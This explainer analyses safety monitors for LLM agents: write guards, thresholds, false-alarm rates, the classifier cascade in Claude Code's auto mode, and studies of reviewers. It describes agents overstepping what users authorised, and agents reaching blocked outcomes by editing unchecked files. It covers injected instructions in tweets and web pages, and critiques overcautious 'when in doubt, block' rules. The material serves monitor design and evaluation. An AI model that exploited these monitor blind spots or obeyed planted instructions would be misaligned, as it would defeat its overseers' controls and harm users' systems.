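| An audit updates the snapshot's record | Block | Block | Allow |
| A note appears in a separate table | Block | Allow | Allow |

The researchers built sixteen operations of this kind on a real database and timed each change to happen just before the agent's write. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the any-change guard blocked every write, the version guard blocked 80%, and the condition guard blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered. With no guard, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe.

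The 80% figure depends on the experiment's mix of harmless changes, four-fifths of which altered the version number. In a separate test with simulated traffic, the version guard's false alarms rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempted writes as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A guard like this could work well on a quiet database but badly on a busy one where most updates are routine.

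### Reducing systematic false alarms

One remedy is to train the monitor on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that look harmful. For StepGuard, Zheng, Li and colleagues generated runs in groups. Each group contains an unsafe run and two safe ones that start the same way but diverge at the risky step. In one safe run the agent refuses to go on, and in the other it finds a safe way to continue. The group also includes a harmless run with the same tools, so that the monitor can't learn to treat the tools as a sign of danger. Adding these harmless runs, without increasing the number of training examples, raised F1 on one test from 69.2 to 75.2. F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

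They also gave more weight in training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. This reduced false alarms from about 25% of safe examples to 22%, but misses rose from 12% to 14%, so part of the improvement came from trading one kind of error for the other. A false-alarm rate of 22% on difficult test cases is still high. Hard negatives help mainly with the kinds of harmless events included in the training data.

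Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, consulted experts and updated the training data, after which the classifier blocked 85% fewer harmless queries. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the 85% as a cut in biology blocks overall. Either way, the original rules blocked a lot of work that Anthropic later judged acceptable. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through or which change mattered most. Anthropic kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, where harmless and dangerous requests are hardest to tell apart.

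Giving the monitor evidence of what the user intended and authorised should help most when an action is harmful only if it's done without permission. The evidence has to be reliable, though, and anyone can type "I'm on the blue team." Campbell proposes that the surrounding system supply the authorisation as a separate signal. For example, a company's account records could confirm that a user belongs to its security team. The Scale study didn't test this.

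Zheng, Long and colleagues tested whether the source of a fact matters. A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write when the guard took that number from the agent's proposal, and none did when the runtime, the software that runs the agent, recorded it. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If that wrong number matched the record's new version, the guard allowed the write.

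A narrower rule, such as the condition guard, can remove many false alarms, but whoever writes it has to list every condition that matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested five hazards outside the listed conditions, and the condition guard missed all of them. In one, an approval expired before the agent used it to grant access. The guard checked that the approval existed but not that it was still valid. The version guard caught this hazard and two others because all three changed the record itself. It missed the other two, which involved changes elsewhere in the database.

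A missing condition can be hard to add correctly. One hazard was that another job might start using a file just before the agent deleted it. The researchers added a check for this, but it failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the check could run before the other job's change became visible. They fixed this by making the two operations take turns, which increased the typical deletion time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

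Narrow rules can also give the agent a useful reason for a block. After a correct block, agents retried the unsafe action 26.6% of the time when told only that the version had changed, and 5.2% of the time when told that a safety condition had failed. Both messages included the current data.

The narrow rule is better when the developer can list all of an action's conditions. When the list is likely to have gaps and the action is hard to undo, the version guard's extra false alarms may be worth accepting.

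### When an attacker writes the context

The main objection to giving a monitor more context is that some of it may come from an attacker. If the monitor reads the web pages an agent has visited, a page could contain a false statement that the user approved deleting every remote branch. A monitor that relies on that statement will miss a harmful action.

Context can also cause false alarms when nobody is trying to fool the monitor. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe answers and attached each one first to a safe question, then to an unsafe one. They asked the guard models to judge only the answer, so the verdict should have stayed the same. With the unsafe question attached, the share of answers labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging questions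 and answers. Making clear which text to judge and which is only background seems to prevent much of this error.

The developer can also choose the monitor's context based on who controls it. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't alter the user's messages or the runtime's records. The agent's explanation is less trustworthy because it may repeat claims from the page, which is a good reason for Claude Code's classifier to leave such explanations out. If the monitor needs a fact from the environment, it can often look it up directly. For instance, it could query the server to check whether a branch has been merged and accept only a yes or a no, which gives an attacker little room to persuade it.

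A monitor with this restricted view can still catch many attacks. In one of StepGuard's test cases, a user asks an agent to read a tweet. The tweet contains an instruction to block several shopping sites on the company's network, and the agent proposes to block them. A monitor could recognise the problem without seeing the tweet, because the user asked the agent only to read something and the agent is about to change the network. The restricted view works less well when the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The monitor then has to read the document to find out what the user authorised, and an attacker may have written part of it.

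## Setting the threshold by the costs of misses and false alarms

Better evidence reduces the overlap between the scores of harmful and acceptable actions, but some nearly always remains, so the developer still has to choose a threshold. The right choice depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each do.

### The cost rule

Suppose an action with a given score has probability *p* of being harmful, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the monitor raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If it raises no alarm, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is at least as cheap when

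(1 − *p*) × C_false ≤ *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a team must spend 500 minutes on repairs if an agent deletes the wrong remote branches. If a false alarm only causes a one-minute retry, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. If a false alarm kills a three-hour run, the threshold is 180/680, or about 26%. A deletion with a 5% chance of being harmful should trigger an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

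The same costs can be applied to the earlier example of 200 scored actions, 20 of them harmful:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 minute | Total cost if it costs 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on everything | 180 | 0 | 180 | 32,400 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 0 | **90** | 16,200 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 1 | 536 | 6,980 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4 | 2,009 | **3,620** |
| 0.8 | 1 | 11 | 5,501 | 5,680 |
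| No alarms | 0 | 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The best threshold is 0.2 when false alarms do little harm, even though half of the acceptable actions then raise an alarm. It rises to 0.6 when false alarms do a lot of harm, and the developer is then better off accepting four misses than losing more runs.

The probability *p* also depends on the base rate. In this example, 47% of the actions scored between 0.6 and 0.8 are harmful. If harmful actions were ten times rarer but had the same distribution of scores, that share would fall to about 8%. The monitor with expensive false alarms should then use a threshold of 0.8, even though the monitor and the costs are the same.

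Two of the rule's assumptions often fail. One is that the developer knows *p*. A score of 0.6 from a language model doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm unless somebody has checked how often actions with that score turn out to be harmful. The other is that nothing is lost when an alarm is correct. If the alarm comes too late to prevent most of the damage, C_miss should be replaced by the amount the alarm saves. An alarm that saves only 20 of the 500 minutes is worth raising when the chance of harm is above 4.8% if a false alarm wastes one minute, but only above 90% if a false alarm wastes three hours.

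### Limiting false alarms instead

Developers often can't quantify the harm of a miss. They can instead set a limit on the false-alarm rate and catch as many harmful actions as possible within it. Neyman and Pearson worked out the best way to do this in 1933. Developers calculate how many times more likely each score is among harmful actions than among acceptable ones. They then raise alarms on actions, starting with those with the highest ratios, until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. No other rule based on the same score has a higher detection rate within that limit.

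The cost rule sorts actions in the same order. Only the threshold differs, and it depends on the base rate and the costs of misses and false alarms.

A false-alarm limit suits a monitor for rare harms, because the developer can set the threshold from acceptable runs alone. It also suits a team that can review only a fixed number of alarms a day, if the volume of work is steady. The cost rule is better when the developer can estimate both costs and the probability of harm, especially if false alarms cost much more in some situations than in others. The same monitor could then use a low threshold during a short task and a higher one near the end of a long run that would have to start again if stopped.

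Choosing a limit on false alarms still implies a judgment about costs. In the example, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of acceptable actions leads to a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch 3 more harmful actions but add 27 false alarms, while raising it to 0.8 would avoid 8 false alarms but miss 7 more harmful actions. The 5% limit therefore minimizes the total cost only if a false alarm costs between one-ninth and seven-eighths as much as a miss, or between about 56 and 438 minutes if a miss costs 500 minutes. A developer whose false alarms cost one minute each would lose most of the monitor's value with this limit.

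### ROC curves and their area

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. In the example, thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give these points:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate, per acceptable action | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 100% |

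A monitor that guesses at random lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve, and a better signal raises the curve.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

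The area under the ROC curve can be misleading because it includes false-alarm rates too high to accept in practice. Suppose monitor A catches nothing until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, then catches everything. Its area is 0.95. Monitor B catches 60% of harmful actions without any false alarms but does no better than chance on the rest, so its area is 0.80. If the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of acceptable actions, B catches about 60% of the harmful ones and A catches none. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a monitor can catch nothing in that range and still have an area close to 1.

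For a developer with a fixed limit on false alarms, the detection rate at that limit and the monitor's actual false-alarm rate on new data are therefore more useful.

### PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a monitor that predicts whether an LLM agent's run will fail. After each step, the monitor records the agent's action, the tool it used, the result and other details in a standard format. It converts the words in this record to numbers and represents the step as a mixture of 16 or 32 learned categories. A small neural network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), combines this mixture with its summary of the earlier steps and estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

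The researchers trained the monitor using only whether each completed run had succeeded. They set each threshold with a separate group of successful runs, aiming for alarms on no more than 10% of such runs. Across four sets of agent tasks, the average share of failed runs detected ranged from 56.1% on WebArena (website tasks) to 93.0% on τ²-Bench (customer service tasks).

The false-alarm rate on new runs sometimes exceeded the 10% target. The highest average for any setting was 13.1% of successful runs, on τ²-Bench. The test tasks also appeared in the training data, though in different runs, so these results don't show how well PrefixGuard would work on unfamiliar tasks.

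How far ahead a monitor predicts failure affects how useful its alarms are. On τ²-Bench, a monitor that predicted failure within the next three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs, with an average of 17% of the run remaining at the first alarm. One that predicted failure at any later point in the run caught 87.8%, with an average of 55% remaining. Both averages count missed runs as zero. The second monitor could save more computing time even though it catches fewer failures.

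A monitor simpler than PrefixGuard flagged runs whose mix of tool calls looked unusual. It caught every failed run in three of the four sets of tasks, with false alarms on 7% to 10% of successful runs. By those rates alone, it beats PrefixGuard. But its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left, when stopping would usually save little time.

Huang and colleagues also built finite-state monitors, which are easier to inspect. Such a monitor moves between a limited number of states as it reads the run, and each state has a fixed risk score. For comparison with their main method, they trained 48 of these monitors directly on the step records, one for each combination of four sets of tasks, four size limits and three random starting points. With the same 10% target, 25 of the 48 raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena.

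The GRU that issues PrefixGuard's warnings didn't have this problem, but the finite-state version that Huang and colleagues derived from its categories did. On WebArena, they set the threshold using 136 successful runs, and the 10% target allowed at most 12 of them to raise an alarm. In every version they trained, at least 15 successful runs reached the highest-risk state. An alarm on that state would exceed the target, so the threshold had to be higher than every state's score.

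These silent monitors still scored well on the summary measure Huang and colleagues used, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against detection rate, and the area under it, like the ROC area, combines results from many thresholds. On WebArena, the finite-state monitors kept 90% to 97% of the GRU's area but caught no failures at the chosen limit. The area measured how well a monitor ranked individual steps, while the limit applied to whole runs, which probably widened the gap between the two results.

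Monitors with more states were silent less often. On SkillsBench, another of the four sets, finite-state monitors with 9 to 14 states were silent in 13 of 24 cases. A version with 80 to 167 states was silent in only one, although the area changed by less than 0.03. The additional states produced more distinct scores, which gave the developer more thresholds to choose from.

### Cascades and Claude Code's auto mode

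Checking every action carefully is slow and expensive, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a cascade with a quick stage and a careful one. Simpler rules let many actions through before either stage runs.

Anthropic divides actions into three groups. Tools that only read or search run unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the user can review and undo them with version control. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

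Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, withholding the agent's explanations and the tool results. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Both stages read the same material. Anthropic measured them on three separate test sets, two of which supplied the error rates given earlier:

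| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only cancel alarms. If the quick stage lets a harmful action through, the careful stage never sees it, so however good the second stage becomes, the cascade will miss at least 6.6% of actions like those in the middle column. In general, if the first stage has false-alarm rate *f*₁ and miss rate *m*₁, and the second has rates *f*₂ and *m*₂ on the actions it receives, then

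false-alarm rate of the cascade = *f*₁ × *f*₂

miss rate of the cascade = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

Anthropic's figures imply that the careful stage cancels about 95% of the quick stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct alarms on real overreaching actions. Anthropic could catch more harmful actions by making the quick stage flag more, which would mean running the careful stage more often, or by making the careful stage cancel fewer alarms.

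Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common harmful calls are and how much harm misses and false alarms do. The second stage removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 acceptable calls, but adds about one miss for every ten harmful calls. If a false alarm wastes one minute and a miss wastes 500, it saves time overall when there are fewer than about 16 harmful calls per 10,000 acceptable ones. If each false alarm instead killed a three-hour run, that limit would rise to about 2,800. Harmful calls are probably rare enough in ordinary coding for the second stage to be a good choice, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they occur.

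The miss rates are less certain than the false-alarm rates. Anthropic collected the 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the set, and a classifier might well miss more of it. The synthetic data leaks are more numerous but cover only one kind of harm.

These figures are also for an older version. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes changes that give the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no new false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better evidence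 and how much from blocking more actions.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but its limits are easy to overstep. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also holds jobs for other tickets and other people. The other tasks involved deleting old branches, restarting faulty services and clearing out stored files. The researchers wrote 128 requests that varied in how vague they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

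The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each one with a fixed list of what the user had authorised, and its judgements matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
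| All actions | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, and the classifier missed 70.3% of those it checked. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing either figure with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The results show how auto mode performs on difficult cases, but not how often users meet them.

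The false alarms matter as much as the misses here. The classifier blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so it sits close to the diagonal of the ROC plot and did about as well as blocking three actions in ten at random. If all the tasks were like this, no threshold would fix the problem, because the scores would carry almost no information about what the user had authorised.

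The combined figures somewhat understate the classifier's performance because the mix of actions differed between tasks. Among the job cancellations it checked, it blocked 15 of 30 unauthorised actions and 6 of 17 authorised ones, which is better than guessing. Most of the false alarms came from service restarts, where the agent retried blocked commands, which triggered more false alarms. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once, so the rates for individual tasks are rough.

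One likely cause of the misses and false alarms is that Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input to keep out planted instructions. Without the list of jobs that the server returned, the classifier often can't determine whether a job belongs to the user.

The classifier was stricter when the request involved shared or production systems, where mistakes do more damage. Its behaviour changed roughly as if its threshold had been lowered:

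| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk systems | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Higher-risk systems | 25.3% | 34.8% |

Under the cost rule, the threshold should be lower when misses do more harm, so the change was in a sensible direction. But the classifier separated the two kinds of action so poorly that the extra blocks also stopped authorised work.

A developer shouldn't tune a threshold on a test like this, because 57% of the actions the classifier checked were unauthorised, which is surely far more than in ordinary use. At that base rate, a developer following the cost rule would block every action even if each false alarm wasted 180 minutes and each miss wasted 500.

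A lower threshold would have no effect on the file edits, because auto mode allows them without checking. Each test project contained files that recorded the state of the jobs or services, and the agent often edited those files directly when it couldn't find the proper command. The cascade has the same limitation, since its later checks don't run on anything the quick stage lets through.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two more cases of missing evidence. In one, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and auto mode allowed it. The tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, so the harm wasn't visible in the request or the command. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no damage,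 and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, a short delay compared with the harm it could prevent.

### "When in doubt, block"

Many safety rules for agents amount to "when in doubt, block." Spelled out, the argument runs:

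1. The monitor can't rule out that this action is harmful.
2. If the action is harmful, allowing it will cost much more than blocking an acceptable action would.
3. Blocking the action will prevent the harm.
4. So the monitor should block it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises because they leave out how likely the harm is. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, a 1% chance of harm justifies a block. If it costs only about three times as much, the same chance doesn't, since the expected cost of allowing the action is 5 minutes and the expected cost of blocking it is 178. To justify blocking on a slight doubt, the argument needs a further premise, that a false alarm costs so much less than a miss that the difference outweighs the low probability of harm.

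In auto mode, a false alarm usually does little harm, because the blocked agent gets a reason and can try another way. The quick stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5% would add about eight or nine false alarms to a run with 100 checked calls, a minor delay if each takes a minute. If every false alarm ended the run and the errors were independent, only about one run in 7,000 would finish, and the quick stage's instruction to "err on the side of blocking" would make the agent useless.

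Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks. Taken literally, it covers nearly every action, because a monitor can almost never rule out harm. Doubt is a good reason to block an action only if doubtful actions are harmful more often than others. In Ji and colleagues' test they weren't, since 55% of the actions the classifier blocked were unauthorised, compared with 58% of those it checked and allowed.

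Premise 3 fails if the agent can reach the same result by a route that nobody checks. An agent that can't run a command to delete stored records may instead edit the file that lists them, without trying to evade the monitor. A false alarm then does as much harm as before, but a correct alarm prevents much less harm than a miss would have caused.

Some harms, such as leaking a company's passwords, are often so bad that almost any doubt is enough reason to block the action. This is one reason to give different kinds of action different thresholds. Anthropic now has a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier is meant never to approve. The user can still run such a command personally, which keeps the cost of a false alarm down. But no developer can treat the cost of a miss as unlimited, because the threshold would then be zero and the monitor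 would block everything that had any chance of causing harm.

The argument also depends on blocking and allowing being the only choices. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when an action is high-risk but may be authorised. Suppose that asking takes five minutes and always gets the right answer, a miss loses 500 minutes, and a false block loses 180. On average, asking loses less time than allowing when the chance of harm is above 1%, and less than blocking when it is below about 97%. The monitor then needs two thresholds and should ask about any action that falls between them, which covers nearly every uncertain case. This result depends on people answering correctly, but in Anthropic's own study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

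## Why most alarms can be false, and what reviewers then do

How seriously a reviewer should take each alarm from a monitor depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low. If harmful actions are rare, false alarms from a small fraction of the acceptable ones can still far outnumber correct alarms.

### From a false-alarm rate to precision

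Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 83% for the two stages of auto mode combined. A monitor with those rates would flag about 8 of the harmful actions and about 40 of the 9,990 acceptable ones, so its precision would be about 17%. The quick stage alone, with a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a detection rate of 93.4%, would raise about 9 correct alarms and 849 false ones, a precision of about 1%.

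Bayes' rule gives the general formula. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Precision, both stages | Precision, quick stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 68% | 10% |
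| 1,000 | 96% | 55% |

Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises precision when they are rare. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a two-stage monitor that caught all of them would have a precision of only 20%. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 29%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about one false alarm per 1,200 acceptable actions.

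An alarm with 17% precision is still informative. It raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.1% to 17%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.02%. If we count a false alarm as one minute lost and a miss as 500, as we did earlier, the monitor should still block every action it flags.

Low precision is a bigger problem when somebody has to investigate each alarm. At five minutes per alarm, the two-stage monitor's 48 alarms take four hours to review. The quick stage's 858 alarms take about 72 hours, and the reviewer finds only about one more harmful action.

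### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Computer security researchers ran into this problem long before LLM agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

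A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Cutting its detection rate to 70% would lower precision only to 58%. If it still caught every intrusion but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day for two real intrusions, and its precision would be about 2%.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions the detector is likely to catch. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his example allowed. A few came close to the target, but he left open whether they would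 do as well on real networks.

The calculation assumes that somebody responds to each alarm separately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of waiting before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting helps if later alarms add new evidence. In the two-stage example, a second alarm whose errors were independent of the first alarm's would raise the probability of harm from 17% to about 98%. But repeated alarms often share a cause, and then the second one adds little evidence.

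### Counting actions or runs

A user experiences false alarms over a whole run. If the monitor checks *n* acceptable actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 0.4% per action, this gives:

| Actions checked in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 55% | 0.8 |
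| 1,000 | 98% | 4 |

A developer who wants no more than 5% of 200-action runs to include a false alarm would need a rate of about one false alarm per 3,900 actions.

False alarms tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect many actions. Suppose they come in groups of four, each caused by an agent retrying a command that the monitor keeps blocking. The average is still 0.8 false alarms per 200-action run, but only about 18% of runs contain any, compared with 55% when false alarms are independent.

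When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer runs but disrupt each affected run more. If errors were independent, false alarms alone would reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row in about one in 80,000 runs of 200 actions. If they came in groups of four, they would reach the limit in every affected run, which is 18% of all runs.

False alarms can also cluster by type of work, as with the monitor that wrongly flagged deletions of temporary files. Most users then see almost none, while a few see them in nearly every run.

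The one per-session figure Anthropic has published comes from a customer, the payroll software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. If each checked action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions.

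Precision also depends on whether the monitor flags actions or whole runs. The 10,000 actions in the earlier example could come from 50 runs of 200 actions each. If the 10 harmful actions fall in ten different runs, the monitor will flag about 9 of those runs and 22 of the 40 clean ones, so about 30% of flagged runs will contain a harmful action. If all 10 fall in the same run, under 4% of flagged runs will. Precision per action is 17% in both cases.

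Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem. He treated ten log records as one event. If his detector had classified each record separately with the same false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have raised 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

### Flagged sessions at Snowflake

The cloud data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged in internal data. The detector looks mainly for people using agents for hacking or other unauthorised purposes. Reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome:

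| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

The confirmed cases are 3.4% of the total. Even if all 28 unsettled cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Most flagged sessions were legitimate work, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks, whose mechanics resembled those of an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence could replace knowing the context.

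Snowflake warns that these results don't measure the detector's accuracy in production. The detector chose which sessions were reviewed, so the review can't show how many harmful ones the detector missed. We also can't calculate the false-alarm rate without knowing how many sessions the detector examined. The 561 false alarms would be about 0.6% of 100,000 sessions, but about 11% of 5,000. The results also come from one company's account of its own product, and a company whose staff do a lot of security work probably has more sessions that look like attacks than most companies do.

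### Why benchmarks give higher precision

False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms on benchmarks, which are sets of cases that researchers assemble for testing. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of several monitors' alarms that fell on safe runs. Its headline range, 39.4% to 57.9%, covers the first four rows below. The last two rows come from a larger test in the same paper.

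| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG (4B) | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

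Yan and colleagues call the headline figures a high false-positive rate, but the figures are the share of alarms that were false, which depends on how many unsafe runs each benchmark contains. The same monitor, the 4B version of AgentDoG, looks far better on Agent-SafetyBench than on TraceSafe. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the base rate of unsafe runs may not explain the whole gap.

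Researchers fill benchmarks with harmful cases because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. The added harmful cases inflate precision. The two-stage monitor in the earlier example had 17% precision. On a benchmark where half the actions were harmful, its precision would be 99.5%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

In the Agent-SafetyBench test, agents ran 1,400 cases three times each, for 4,200 runs. AgentDoG raised 2,214 correct alarms and 213 false ones, a precision of 91%. At least 53% of the runs were therefore unsafe, which leaves at most 1,986 safe runs and a false alarm rate of at least 10.7%. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, a monitor with that false alarm rate would have a precision of at most about 9%. AgentDoG might do better in ordinary use, where safe runs probably look less suspicious than those in a safety test.

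A developer can therefore estimate precision in the field by putting the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates into Bayes' rule with a realistic base rate. The estimate is reliable only if field cases are about as hard as the benchmark's.

### Sorting the false alarms from the correct ones

Yan and colleagues found that starting with the alarms the monitor scored as least suspicious barely helps a reviewer with limited time clear the likely false alarms first. Their first four tests produced 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. Of the 27 alarms scored as least suspicious, 12 were false, about as many as in a random choice of 27.

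For each test, their alternative starts with 40 runs that raised no alarm and that somebody has verified as safe. A model learns from these runs and many unlabelled alarms to rank alarms by how likely they are to be false. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the labelled examples all belong to one class, here the safe runs.

The monitor passed all 40 safe examples and flagged every false alarm, so a model that learned to tell the examples from the alarms would largely copy the monitor's mistakes. To counter this, Yan and colleagues shift the safe examples' numerical representations towards the boundary between runs the monitor passed and runs it flagged. They also reduce the penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe.

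Models trained this way from different random starts still rank alarms differently, so the researchers train three and then train a final model on the median of their rankings. They then adjust the final model's ranking based on how similar the alarms are to groups of safe runs and to one another.

About 23 of the first 27 alarms in the resulting list were false. The best existing method found 17 false alarms in its first 27, and a small language model that reread each run found 18. The list is less reliable further down. A randomly chosen false alarm would rank above a randomly chosen correct one only about 62% of the time.

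On Agent-SafetyBench, the first 5% of the list contained the roughly 200 alarms ranked most likely to be false. Of these, 94 were false, compared with 34 when the monitor's own score set the order. More than half of the alarms in that first 5% were still correct, so dismissing them automatically would have discarded over 100 real problems. Yan and colleagues intend the list only to set the order of human review, and they leave every alarm in force.

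### When people approve nearly everything

Ranking alarms for review helps only if reviewers can recognise a harmful action. The manual permission prompts in Claude Code test whether they can. A system that prompts the user about every action it checks in effect raises an alarm on each one, so its precision equals the base rate. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms.

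Users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic's study of paid testers measured attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier:

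| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped only 6 more.

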